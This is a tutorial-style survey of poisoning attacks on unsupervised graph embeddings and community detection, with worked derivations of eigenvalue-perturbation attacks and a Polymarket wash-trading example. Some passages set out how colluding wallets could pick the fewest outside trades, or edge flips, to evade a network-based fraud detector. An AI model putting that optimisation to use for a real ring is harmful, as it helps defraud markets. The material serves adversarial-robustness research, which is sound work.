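# Poisoning unsupervised graph embeddings and community detection

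## Graphs, embeddings, communities and the attacker who changes edges

Graph poisoning means deliberately changing a network's connections before an algorithm learns from it. The algorithms considered here are unsupervised, meaning they work without labels. Embedding algorithms turn each member of the network into a short vector of numbers, so that members with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Community detection algorithms divide the members into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. An attacker who can add or remove a few connections can make the vectors worse, break up the groups, or hide one group among the others. Fraud rings have reason to do this, as do people who don't want outsiders to work out which group they belong to.

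Polymarket is an online prediction market where users trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. Anyone can inflate the market's apparent volume by opening several anonymous wallets and trading between them, which is called wash trading. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such wallets by examining which wallets trade with each other. Each wallet starts with a score for how regularly it closes its positions. The procedure then repeatedly replaces each wallet's score with a weighted average of its starting score and the scores of its trading partners, until the scores stabilize. Wallets that end near 1 almost always close their positions and trade almost only with wallets that do the same. Sirolly and colleagues classed nearly 25% of Polymarket's historical volume as probable wash trading. This figure is an estimate, because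 there is no confirmed list of wash trades to check it against.

The obvious way for colluders to evade detection is to trade with outsiders. Some older detectors search for closed loops of trades that return every wallet to its starting position, and they miss much of the collusive trading when an outsider's order interrupts the loop. The averaged score is more robust and still flags groups that mix in occasional genuine trades. But each trade with an ordinary wallet pulls a colluder's score towards that wallet's score, and enough such trades would bring it below any threshold. Trading with outsiders also costs money. The clusters that Sirolly and colleagues identified, whose orders outsiders sometimes intercepted, typically lost money overall. The group therefore wants to know the fewest outside trades that would evade detection, and which ones to make.

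### Graphs and random walks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. On Polymarket, the nodes are wallets and the edges are trades. Most work on poisoning uses the simplest kind of graph, in which edges have no direction or weight. The adjacency matrix $A$ represents such a graph, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. The degree of node $i$, $k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, is its number of edges. In a graph with $m$ edges, the degrees add up to $2m$ because every edge has two ends.

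A graph of six nodes is enough to follow most of the mathematics by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and the edge 3–4 is the only bridge:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It has seven edges. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2.

A random walk moves at each step to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. A walk at node 3 crosses the bridge with probability 1/3. A walk at node 1 needs at least two steps to reach the other triangle, and it is at node 4 after two steps with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Walks therefore tend to stay for a while in the triangle where they started, so a list of the nodes they visit carries information about the groups.

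### From walks to vectors

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, took a method from language processing and applied it to such lists. Language researchers had learned vectors for words by training each word's vector to predict the words around it in a sentence. DeepWalk treats walks as sentences and nodes as words. It runs as follows:

1. Start a number of random walks from every node, each of a fixed length, and write down the nodes in the order of the visit.
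2. Slide a window along each walk. All nodes up to $w$ places before or after the current node form its context. In the walk 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with $w = 2$, the context of node 3 is {1, 2, 4, 5}. Order and distance inside the window do not count.
3. Give every node a random starting vector of $d$ numbers. For each pair of node and context node, adjust the vectors slightly so that the context node becomes more probable given the node.

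Writing $f(u)$ for the vector of node $u$, the usual form of that probability is

$$\Pr(n \mid u) = \frac{\exp(f(n)\cdot f(u))}{\sum_{v} \exp(f(v)\cdot f(u))}.$$

The numerator grows when the two vectors point the same way, so nodes that appear near the same other nodes on the walks end up with similar vectors, whether or not they share an edge. The denominator sums over every node, which is too slow for a large graph. Perozzi and colleagues avoided this sum by placing the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicting the path to a leaf, which takes about $\log |V|$ operations for $|V|$ nodes. Later methods mostly use negative sampling, which contrasts each real pair with a few random ones. In their main experiments, Perozzi and colleagues used 80 walks per node, a window of 10 and vectors of 128 numbers. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) later showed that the procedure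 amounts to factorising a matrix that can be computed directly from $A$. Attackers find this matrix much easier to work with than sampled walks.

*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) kept the window but changed the walks, so that the next step depends on the previous node as well as the current one. Suppose the walk has just gone from node $t$ to node $v$. Each neighbour $x$ of $v$ gets weight $1/p$ if $x$ is $t$ itself, 1 if $x$ is a neighbour of $t$, and $1/q$ if $x$ is two steps away from $t$. The walk moves to each neighbour with probability proportional to its weight. When $p = q = 1$, the choice is uniform, as in DeepWalk.

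When the walk in the six-node graph reaches node 3 from node 1, returning to 1 has weight $1/p$, moving to 2 has weight 1, and crossing to 4 has weight $1/q$. With $p = 1$, the probability of crossing is 1/3 for $q = 1$, 1/2 for $q = 0.5$ and 1/5 for $q = 2$. Grover and Leskovec illustrated the effect of $q$ on the vectors with a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, in which an edge joins characters who appear together. Clusters of vectors matched the novel's subplots at $q = 0.5$, while at $q = 2$ they matched characters' roles, such as linking one subplot to another.

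LINE, the third method that recurs in the literature on attacks, has no walks at all. Tang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *LINE*, sampled single edges and trained two separate sets of vectors on them. One set captures first-order proximity, meaning the edge itself. For each edge $(i,j)$ the training raises

$$p_1(i,j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-u_i \cdot u_j)},$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two vectors. The other set captures second-order proximity, meaning shared neighbours: every node gets an extra context vector, and the training fits each node's own vector to the context vectors of its neighbours, so nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods move together. The final vector is the two laid end to end. Nodes 3 and 5 in the small graph have no first-order proximity but do have second-order proximity, through node 4. Nodes 1 and 6 have neither, though a DeepWalk window of three or more would still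 pair them whenever a walk went 1, 3, 4, 6.

Because the training uses no labels, one table of vectors can serve many tasks. In node classification, an analyst who knows the labels of some nodes (the topics of papers, say) fits a simple classifier to their vectors and predicts the rest. In link prediction, the analyst scores pairs of nodes by how similar their vectors are and treats high-scoring pairs without an edge as likely missing or future edges. A recommender that suggests products to users can work this way. In community detection, the analyst clusters the vectors into groups. *Community detection in networks using graph embeddings* (2020) found that, on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, the first-order version of LINE slightly outperformed the standard community detection algorithms after careful tuning but did very poorly with its default settings. An attacker who damages the shared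 table may harm every task that uses it, including tasks the attacker never thought about.

### Communities and modularity

Community detection usually skips the vectors and works on the graph itself. A community is a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than chance would give, and a partition assigns every node to one community. To choose between partitions one needs a score, and the most common is modularity:

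$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $L_c$ is the number of edges inside community $c$, $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes, and $m$ is the number of edges in the graph. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside $c$. The second is the share expected if every edge were cut in half and the $2m$ ends were paired at random, because a random end belongs to $c$ with probability $d_c/2m$ and both ends of an edge belong to $c$ with probability roughly $(d_c/2m)^2$. Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over pairs of nodes. Every ordered pair $(i,j)$ inside one community, including each node paired with itself, contributes $A_{ij}$ minus the number of edges expected by chance, $k_i k_j/2m$. Dividing the total by $2m$ gives $Q$, and grouping the pairs by community recovers the first formula.

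For the two triangles, $m = 7$. Each triangle has three inner edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{6}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.357.$$

Other partitions have a lower $Q$. Putting all six nodes in one community gives exactly 0, as it does for any graph, and putting each node in its own community gives −0.173. Moving node 3 into the second triangle's community, which leaves {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, gives 0.122.

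Modularity has known weaknesses, including a tendency to merge small communities in a large graph, which *Resolution limit in community detection* analysed, but it has remained the default. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), a retrospective on the best-known algorithm for maximising modularity, written fifteen years later by the same group, observed that in practice people often treat community detection and modularity optimisation as the same thing.

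### How Louvain and Leiden search

Finding the partition with the highest $Q$ is NP-hard, so people use heuristics for large graphs. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node in its own community. The algorithm goes through the nodes one by one, moving each to the neighbouring community that raises $Q$ most, or leaving it in place if no move raises $Q$. When no single move helps any more, it collapses each community into one node, combines the edges between communities into weighted edges, and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when a full pass changes nothing.

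The speed comes from how cheap one move is to evaluate. Putting a lone node $i$ into community $c$ changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,c}}{m} - \frac{k_i\, d_c}{2m^2},$$

where $k_{i,c}$ is the number of edges from $i$ to $c$. (This is a simplified form of the expression in Blondel and colleagues' paper.) On the two triangles, in the order 1 to 6, the search goes like this. Node 1 gains 0.102 by joining node 2 and only 0.082 by joining node 3, so it joins 2. Node 2 stays. Node 3 gains 0.163 with {1, 2} and 0.051 with node 4, and completes the first triangle. Node 4 would lose 0.071 by following it across the bridge. It ties between 5 and 6, and takes 5. Node 5 then does better with 6 and leaves node 4 on its own. On the second sweep node 4 joins {5, 6} for a gain of 0.163, and the second triangle is complete. Collapsing the triangles into two nodes and merging those would cost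 0.357, so the search ends at the partition one would draw by eye.

The detour of nodes 4 and 5 was harmless here, but it shows that the algorithm's path depends on the order in which it visits the nodes, and the result can too. Blondel and colleagues saw little effect of the order on the final value of $Q$ in early tests. The partition can still differ from run to run, so an experimenter who flips an edge and sees a node change groups has to rule out the node order as the cause. The method is fast. Blondel and colleagues partitioned a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes, and *Network-based drug repurposing for MYH9-related nephritis* (2026) still describes Louvain as one of the most widely used methods for large networks.

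Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a defect in the Louvain algorithm. Sometimes one node is the only link between two halves of a community. If that node moves to another community, the halves may keep the same label even though no path inside the community connects them, because each remaining node is still best placed where it is. Louvain then collapses the community into a single node, which makes the mistake permanent, or nearly so. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

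Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before the collapse. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges them only with other nodes of the same community, and only if they are well connected to it. It chooses at random among the merges that raise the score, favouring larger gains. The collapse then uses these refined pieces, so later rounds can still separate them. Traag and colleagues proved that every community Leiden returns is connected, whereas Louvain can leave two disconnected halves under one label, which matters to anyone trying to break up a group. Leiden is also faster than Louvain, because after the first sweep it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have changed community. On a co-authorship network of 317,080 nodes, its best modularity was 0.839, compared with 0.826 for Louvain.

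### The attacker

The attacker's basic move is an edge flip, which adds an absent edge or removes an existing one. The budget is the maximum number of flips, given as a count or as a share of all edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) wrote the constraint as $\lVert \hat{A} - A \rVert_0 = 2f$. The changed matrix $\hat{A}$ differs from the original $A$ in $2f$ entries for $f$ flips because each flip alters both $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$.

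Attackers differ in their goals. An availability attack aims to make the embedding or partition worse as a whole, while a targeted attack concerns chosen nodes, pairs of nodes or a single community. *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses the name "integrity attack" for attacks on chosen pairs and gives the example of a producer who wants a recommender to match a particular product with more users. Community hiding, also called deception or concealment, is a special case with its own literature. The attacker wants the detection algorithm to stop returning a chosen community as one group.

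Someone who changes edges to hide a community may be a defender rather than an attacker. In *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (Manatova, Moriano and Camp, 2026), the defender might be the operator of an infrastructure network whose clusters would reveal to an intruder which assets depend on one another, and the adversary is the person who runs the community detection. The detector is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a node's vector by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. The paper's structural baseline is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), which removes random edges inside the community and adds random edges to the outside, as a wash trading ring does when it starts dealing with strangers.

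How much the attacker knows also matters. Bojchevski and Günnemann assumed full knowledge of the graph and the method to measure the worst case. A real fraudster may see only part of the graph and not know which algorithm the exchange runs. Such an attacker has to optimise against a surrogate, a simpler model or loss that stands in for the real one, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that flips computed against one method also damage another.

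Studies also differ in which edges they let the attacker change. Sun and colleagues distinguished direct attacks, which may change only edges at the target nodes, from indirect ones, which may change only edges elsewhere. Bojchevski and Günnemann put 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits in one set of experiments. In practice, an attacker may be able to add some edges but delete none, a limit these set-ups do not capture. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, so colluders cannot erase old ones and could not use an attack that works mainly by deleting edges. They can add trades from their own wallets, but they cannot make two strangers trade.

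Random errors are a much weaker test than an attacker. When Grover and Leskovec deleted random edges from a network of bloggers, the quality of the node2vec vectors fell slowly and roughly linearly. Adding random false edges hurt slightly more at first, and then the decline levelled off. They concluded that the method is robust to noise. The experiment did not test carefully chosen edges, and an attacker may succeed with a number of changes that would be harmless at random.

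### Why the attack is poisoning

In security research, an evasion attack alters an input to a trained, fixed model to get a wrong answer, while a poisoning attack alters the data before training so that the model itself comes out wrong. Attacks on random-walk embeddings and on partitions are normally poisoning. DeepWalk's vectors are free parameters, one row for each node of a particular graph, with no fixed formula for computing vectors from a new graph. After a change, the owner samples new walks and trains again. Perozzi and colleagues pointed out that DeepWalk can absorb small changes by continuing the training with walks from the affected region, but those walks run over the altered edges too. Louvain and Leiden keep no trained model and run on whatever graph they are given.

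This makes the attacker's problem awkward. Bojchevski and Günnemann stated it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\hat{A}^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat{A}} \mathcal{L}(\hat{A}, Z^{*}), \qquad Z^{*} = \arg\min_{Z} \mathcal{L}(\hat{A}, Z),$$

where $Z$ is the table of vectors and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss, low for a good embedding. The owner fits the best vectors to the changed graph, and the attacker wants the graph for which even the best vectors are bad. Testing one candidate honestly means retraining the embedding. The six-node graph has 15 possible flips (seven removals and eight additions), so one could try them all. A graph of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million, before one starts to combine them.

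### Benchmark graphs and scores

The graph with 2,810 nodes is Cora, one of three small graphs used in much of the experimental work. The sizes below are for the versions that Bojchevski and Günnemann used.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | 250 flips as a share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations between papers) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 3.1% |
| Citeseer (citations between papers) | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 6.8% |
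| PolBlogs (links between political blogs) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | 1.5% |

Comparing papers can be confusing because some count every edge in both directions, which gives 15,962 for Cora and makes percentage budgets look half as large as they are. Papers also use different versions of the graphs; the Cora of Sun and colleagues has 2,708 nodes. The last column shows that the same number of flips is a modest change to PolBlogs but a substantial one to Citeseer, where a typical node has only three or four edges. All three graphs are much smaller than Polymarket, which has 1.26 million wallets.

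Four scores recur in the experiments:

- **F1** measures node classification as the harmonic mean of precision (how many predicted labels are right) and recall (how many true labels the classifier finds). Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, and macro-F1 averages over classes so that rare ones count equally.
- **Average precision** measures link prediction: rank the node pairs by score, take the precision at the position of each true edge, and average. It is 1 if all true edges come first.
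- **Normalised mutual information** (NMI) measures how much one partition tells about another, from 0 for nothing to 1 for identical partitions.
- **The adjusted Rand index** (ARI) counts the node pairs that two partitions treat alike, together or apart, and corrects for chance, so that random partitions average 0 and identical ones score 1.

If node 3 of the small six-node graph is assigned to the wrong triangle, the NMI with the original partition drops to 0.48 and the ARI to 0.32, although only one node is misplaced. In a graph of thousands of nodes, by contrast, a community of twenty can dissolve completely while both scores stay close to 1. NMI and ARI suit availability attacks, but a study of hiding needs a measure specific to the chosen community.

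## Theory: how one changed edge alters a random-walk embedding

The owner's half of the attacker's two-level problem comes down to one number for each changed graph $\hat{A}$. The attacker wants to maximise this number,

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(\hat{A}) = \min_{Z} \mathcal{L}(\hat{A}, Z),$$

the loss that remains once the owner has trained as well as possible.

With many models, an attacker can find good changes by following the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each input number changes a little. This fails for DeepWalk because its loss depends on the graph only through randomly sampled walks. Suppose the bridge 3–4 in the two-triangle graph had weight 0.99 instead of 1. A walk at node 3 would be slightly less likely to cross it, but any particular list of walks would almost always come out the same, so a derivative computed from that list would be zero. Bojchevski and Günnemann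 avoided the sampling by using the averages that very long walks converge to.

### DeepWalk as a matrix factorisation

Training with negative sampling gives each node two vectors, $x_i$ for the node itself and $y_i$ for its appearances as context. The simplest case is a window of 1, where only direct neighbours form pairs (this is also the second-order version of LINE). Write $z = x_i \cdot y_j$ and $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the derivation in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, the pair $(i,j)$ contributes

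$$A_{ij} \log g(z) + b\, \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \log g(-z)$$

to the quantity that training maximises, where $b$ is the number of random pairs drawn for each real one. The first term rewards a high product for a real edge. The second penalises a high product for pairs that random drawing would produce anyway. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$e^{z} = \frac{2m\,A_{ij}}{b\,k_i k_j}.$$

So the best product of the two vectors is the logarithm of the ratio of the edges observed between $i$ and $j$ to $b$ times the edges expected by chance. Modularity instead subtracts the expected number from the observed number.

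For a longer window, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees and $P = D^{-1}A$, so that an entry of $P^r$ is the probability of going from one node to another in $r$ steps. With a window of $w$, the ratios form the matrix

$$M = \frac{2m}{w\,b} \left( \sum_{r=1}^{w} P^r \right) D^{-1}.$$

On the two triangles, with $w = 2$ and $b = 1$, nodes 1 and 3 get 1.75, because they meet on the walks 1.75 times as often as chance would give. Nodes 1 and 4 get 0.39. Pairs that never meet get 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the usual version first raises every entry below 1 to 1. DeepWalk's vectors then approximately factorise

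$$\tilde{M} = \log(\max(M, 1)).$$

In the small example this clipping wipes out every entry between the two triangles, even the bridge's own, which is 0.78.

The equivalence is approximate because the proof assumes infinitely long walks on a connected, undirected graph with an odd-length cycle. The derivation also assumes that every product $z$ can take its own best value, which isn't possible for all pairs at once when the vectors have few dimensions.

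### The loss that remains

Keeping $K$ numbers per node amounts to replacing $\tilde{M}$ with a matrix of rank $K$. By a standard theorem, the closest such matrix keeps the $K$ largest singular values of $\tilde{M}$ and discards the rest. (Each singular value measures how much of the matrix lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.) With the singular values in decreasing order $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the error is

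$$\mathcal{L}^{*} = \left( \sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2 \right)^{1/2}.$$

This expression contains neither walks nor vectors, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the owner's training problem and only has to choose a graph that makes the value large. This makes the graph harder to compress into $K$ dimensions. $K$ numbers per node describe a graph well when a few strong patterns explain most of which nodes appear together on the walks, and harmful flips add structure that doesn't fit those patterns. *SEA* (2025) recounts a similar observation that attacks on graph neural networks mainly affect the high-rank part of the graph, so some defenders train on a low-rank approximation of it.

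### One flip and one eigenvalue

Computing every singular value afresh for each candidate flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore expressed the sum of powers of $P$ through the solutions of

$$A u = \lambda D u.$$

For a connected graph, the largest $\lambda$ is 1, and its eigenvector has the same value at every node. The eigenvalues for the two triangles are 1, 0.795, −0.167, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.629. The eigenvector for 0.795 separates the groups. Scaled so that $u^{\top}Du = 1$, it is 0.315 at nodes 1 and 2, 0.186 at node 3, −0.186 at node 4, and −0.315 at nodes 5 and 6. Its eigenvalue is high because a walk seldom moves from one triangle to the other.

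Now flip the pair $(i,j)$, with $s = +1$ for an added edge and $s = -1$ for a removed one. The change $\Delta A$ has the entry $s$ at $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, and the change $\Delta D$ has $s$ at the two places on the diagonal that belong to $i$ and $j$. The new eigenvalue and eigenvector satisfy

$$(A + \Delta A)(u + \Delta u) = (\lambda + \Delta\lambda)(D + \Delta D)(u + \Delta u).$$

Subtracting the original equation and dropping every product of two changes leaves

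$$(A - \lambda D)\,\Delta u + \Delta A\, u = \lambda\, \Delta D\, u + \Delta\lambda\, D u.$$

Multiply both sides from the left by $u^{\top}$. The first term vanishes, because $A$ and $D$ are symmetric and $(A - \lambda D)u = 0$. What remains is

$$\Delta\lambda \approx u^{\top}(\Delta A - \lambda\, \Delta D)\,u = s\left[\, 2u_i u_j - \lambda (u_i^2 + u_j^2) \,\right].$$

Given $\lambda$ and $u$, the estimate takes a handful of multiplications per flip. It depends on the scaling $u^{\top}Du = 1$. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, print the same formula divided by $u^{\top}Du$, which is safer for anyone whose software scales eigenvectors differently. (The conference poster by Bojchevski and Günnemann has a plus sign before $\lambda\,\Delta D$; the minus sign is correct.)

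The bracket also equals $-(u_i - u_j)^2 + (1-\lambda)(u_i^2 + u_j^2)$. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, an added edge lowers the eigenvalue by about the squared difference between its endpoints' entries in the eigenvector, so edges between opposite ends of the graph have the largest effect.

For adding the edge 1–6 to the two triangles, $2u_1u_6 = -0.198$ and $\lambda(u_1^2 + u_6^2) = 0.158$. The formula predicts a drop of 0.356, from 0.795 to 0.440, but the exact value is 0.577. By symmetry the 15 possible flips are of only five kinds:

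| Flip | Predicted second eigenvalue | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1–6 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Add 1–4 | 0.572 | 0.658 |
| Remove 1–2 | 0.755 | 0.737 |
| Remove 1–3 | 0.785 | 0.804 |
| Remove 3–4 | 0.919 | 1 |

When edge 1–3 is removed, the eigenvalue rises slightly, but the formula predicts that it falls. The formula still ranks the five kinds of flips correctly, and the ranking matters more than the values to an attacker who only wants the best flips.

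The errors have two sources. First, adding edge 1–6 raises the degrees of two nodes, which raises $u^{\top}Du$ from 1 to 1.198. Dividing by this new value would give 0.498 instead of 0.440. The rest of the error arises because the formula treats the eigenvector as fixed. In the exact new eigenvector, node 1 has become a border node with the same value as node 3, and node 2's value is 1.73 times as large in magnitude.

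Both effects shrink quickly as the graph grows. Because the terms $k_i u_i^2$ add up to 1, the degree-weighted average of $u_i^2$ is $1/(2m)$, which is 1/14 for the two triangles and 1/15,962 for Cora. The estimated change is about this size, while the dropped terms are products of two changes and so usually far smaller. These are only averages, though. Some eigenvectors are concentrated almost entirely on a few nodes, such as a small group connected to the rest by one edge, and a flip there can have as large an effect as on the small graph. The formula also requires the eigenvalue to differ from all others. The two triangles have the eigenvalue −0.5 twice, so its eigenvectors are not unique, and the formula's result depends on which ones the software returns.

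### From eigenvalues to a list of flips

The loss needs singular values, and the estimate gives eigenvalues. A bound connects them. Let $S = \left(\sum_{r=1}^{w} P^r\right)D^{-1}$, which is $M$ without its leading factor, and let $k_{\min}$ be the smallest degree in the graph. Then

$$\sigma_p(S) \le \frac{1}{k_{\min}} \left| \sum_{r=1}^{w} \lambda_{\pi(p)}^{\,r} \right|,$$

where $\pi$ simply sorts the right-hand sides in decreasing order. Bojchevski and Günnemann put the estimated eigenvalues into this bound, call the results $\tilde{\sigma}_p$, and use

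$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}} = \frac{2m + 2s}{w\,b} \left( \sum_{p>K} \tilde{\sigma}_p^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

as the surrogate for the real loss. It leaves out the logarithm, because nobody has a formula for how the logarithm of each entry changes a matrix's singular values.

The smallest degree, $k_{\min}$, can distort the bound. Removing edge 1–2 from the two triangles lowers $k_{\min}$ from 2 to 1, which doubles the factor in front of every term regardless of how the true singular values change. This problem doesn't arise in a graph that already has nodes with a single edge, because the algorithm never isolates a node and so $k_{\min}$ can't fall below 1.

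The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the original graph once.
2. Collect candidates. For removals these are all edges, except that each node keeps one edge chosen at random. For additions they are a random sample of absent edges, 20,000 in the experiments, or about 0.5% of the absent edges in Cora.
3. Estimate the surrogate loss for each candidate as if it were the only flip.
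4. Take the $f$ candidates with the highest loss.

Step 4 ignores how flips affect each other. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried recomputing the exact eigenvalues from time to time and saw no benefit. They got better results by first adding several times too many edges at random and then using the surrogate to choose which ones to remove.

The total running time is of the order of $|V||E| + C\,|V| \log |V|$ for $C$ candidates. The first term is for computing the eigenvectors and the second is for sorting the estimated values once per candidate. On the benchmark graphs, the eigenvalue estimates took a few seconds. The method scales poorly to much larger graphs because the surrogate sums over all values beyond the $K$-th and therefore needs nearly all the eigenvectors. For Polymarket's 1.26 million wallets, these would form a table of about 1.6 trillion numbers.

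"Harder to compress" does not mean "harder to divide into groups". On the two triangles, the best flip depends on how many numbers the owner keeps. The table gives the surrogate, here computed with exact eigenvalues, and the loss with the logarithm, for $w = 2$ and $b = 1$. The two have different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| Graph | Surrogate, K = 1 | With logarithm, K = 1 | Surrogate, K = 2 | With logarithm, K = 2 |
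|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.24 | 1.82 | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| 3–4 removed | 6.18 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 1–6 added | 3.98 | 1.38 | 1.59 | 0.80 |

Cutting the bridge raises the loss for $K = 1$, because one number per node describes two separate groups badly. For $K = 2$, two numbers per node are enough, and the same cut makes the graph easier to compress. Adding edge 1–6 makes the groups less distinct, yet the loss with the logarithm falls for both values of $K$. The surrogate rises slightly for $K = 2$, entirely because of the factor $2m + 2s$, which grows with every added edge. That factor is the same for all additions, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it would bias a direct comparison between additions and removals.

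Spectral embedding, an older method that uses eigenvectors directly as node vectors, leads to a different attack. Its loss is the sum of the $K$ smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which are $1 - \lambda$ for the $K$ largest $\lambda$, so the attacker targets the eigenvectors that the embedding keeps. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated that a flip changes such an eigenvalue $\mu$ by about $s[(u_i - u_j)^2 - \mu(u_i^2 + u_j^2)]$. With $K = 2$, the best single flip on the two triangles adds an edge such as 1–6, which raises the second $\mu$ from 0.205 to 0.423.

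### How close the surrogate comes

Bojchevski and Günnemann checked the chain of approximations on Cora. They computed the true eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips and found that the estimates' errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one flip in a graph of thousands of edges barely moves most eigenvalues, so an estimate of "no change" would often have looked good too. The gap between the singular values and their upper bounds was fairly small overall, though it differed between graphs.

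A more informative test compares the surrogate with the real loss, which includes the logarithm. Over 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora, with $K = 32$, the correlation between the two was 0.90. For a gradient-based alternative, the correlation with the real loss was 0.11. This alternative applies the same kind of eigenvalue estimate to $\tilde{M}$ itself, so it keeps the logarithm, and then takes the gradient with respect to $A$. Bojchevski and Günnemann attribute its poor performance to step size, because a gradient describes very small changes while a flip changes an entry of $A$ by 1. Clipping probably makes the estimate worse, because the gradient is zero wherever an entry of $M$ is below 1, even if a full flip would raise that entry above 1. The gradient version also has to hold the whole adjacency matrix in memory, including its zeros.

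The attack uses only the few hundred top-ranked flips, so a correlation between the surrogate and the loss over random candidates is still not quite what the attacker needs. A surrogate can track the loss well on average but be unreliable for the top-ranked flips.

In theory, the missing logarithm is the surrogate's most serious weakness, because the logarithm accounts for much of what sets DeepWalk apart. In *InfiniteWalk*, Chanpuriya and Musco (2020) studied the matrix that DeepWalk approaches as the window grows without limit. Factorising that matrix directly gave vectors that classified nodes poorly, but replacing each entry $x$ with $\log(1 + x/w)$ first, where $w$ is the window length, made them competitive with DeepWalk's. Setting each entry of a closely related matrix to 0 or 1 according to a threshold often worked about as well. A nonlinearity of this kind therefore seems to be what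 DeepWalk adds to older spectral methods, and the surrogate has none. The surrogate should be closest to the real loss for long windows, where $x/w$ is small and the logarithm is nearly linear, and furthest from it for short ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann used a window of 5, and their figure of 0.90 shows that the omission did limited harm there. They also retrained DeepWalk on the poisoned graphs, which is the only way to learn whether a higher loss means worse vectors for a classifier.

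Chang and colleagues extended the low-rank idea to other models. They treated an embedding method as a filter, a polynomial in a matrix built from $A$, applied to the nodes' features. Their attack raises an upper bound on the error in the filtered features when the filter is replaced by a low-rank approximation. LINE, DeepWalk and simple graph convolutional networks (a common kind of GNN) all use filters of this form, with different polynomials in the same eigenvalues. They offered this as an explanation of why attacks transfer between models, since any flip that changes the eigenvalues affects all the filters. This makes some transfer plausible but doesn't predict how much, because two polynomials can weight the same eigenvalues very differently. Their set-up also keeps the model's weights fixed at the values learned from the clean graph, so for GNNs it describes evasion more than poisoning.

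### Attacks on chosen nodes and pairs

The general attack does not need to compute how the vectors move, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the owner minimises. At the owner's minimum, small changes in the vectors leave the loss unchanged to first order, which is also why $\Delta u$ dropped out of the eigenvalue formula. An attacker who targets one node or one pair has a goal other than the training loss, so they must compute how the vectors move.

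Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated the changed eigenvectors with

$$\Delta u \approx -(A - \lambda D)^{+} \left( \Delta A - \Delta\lambda\, D - \lambda\, \Delta D \right) u,$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. The pseudoinverse doesn't depend on the flip, so one computation per eigenvector serves all candidates. This still takes minutes where the eigenvalues took seconds. It is also more fragile, because the pseudoinverse contains one over the distance to each neighbouring eigenvalue, and two nearly equal eigenvalues make the estimate explode. Instead of DeepWalk's real vectors, the attack uses the rows of $U\sum_r \Lambda^r$, with the eigenvectors in $U$ and the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. Bojchevski and Günnemann saw no significant difference in how well these stand-ins served later tasks.

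To get a node misclassified, the attacker considers only flips at that node. A classifier trained on the clean vectors estimates the probability of each class, and the attacker picks the flips that most reduce the margin, which is the probability of the node's true class minus that of the most probable other class. This attack needs labels, even though the embedding is unsupervised. To attack link prediction, the attacker fixes a set of target pairs and picks the flips that most reduce average precision on them, without flipping the pairs themselves. Chang and colleagues measured the node attack at 147 seconds per target node on Citeseer, compared with 13 seconds for their own method.

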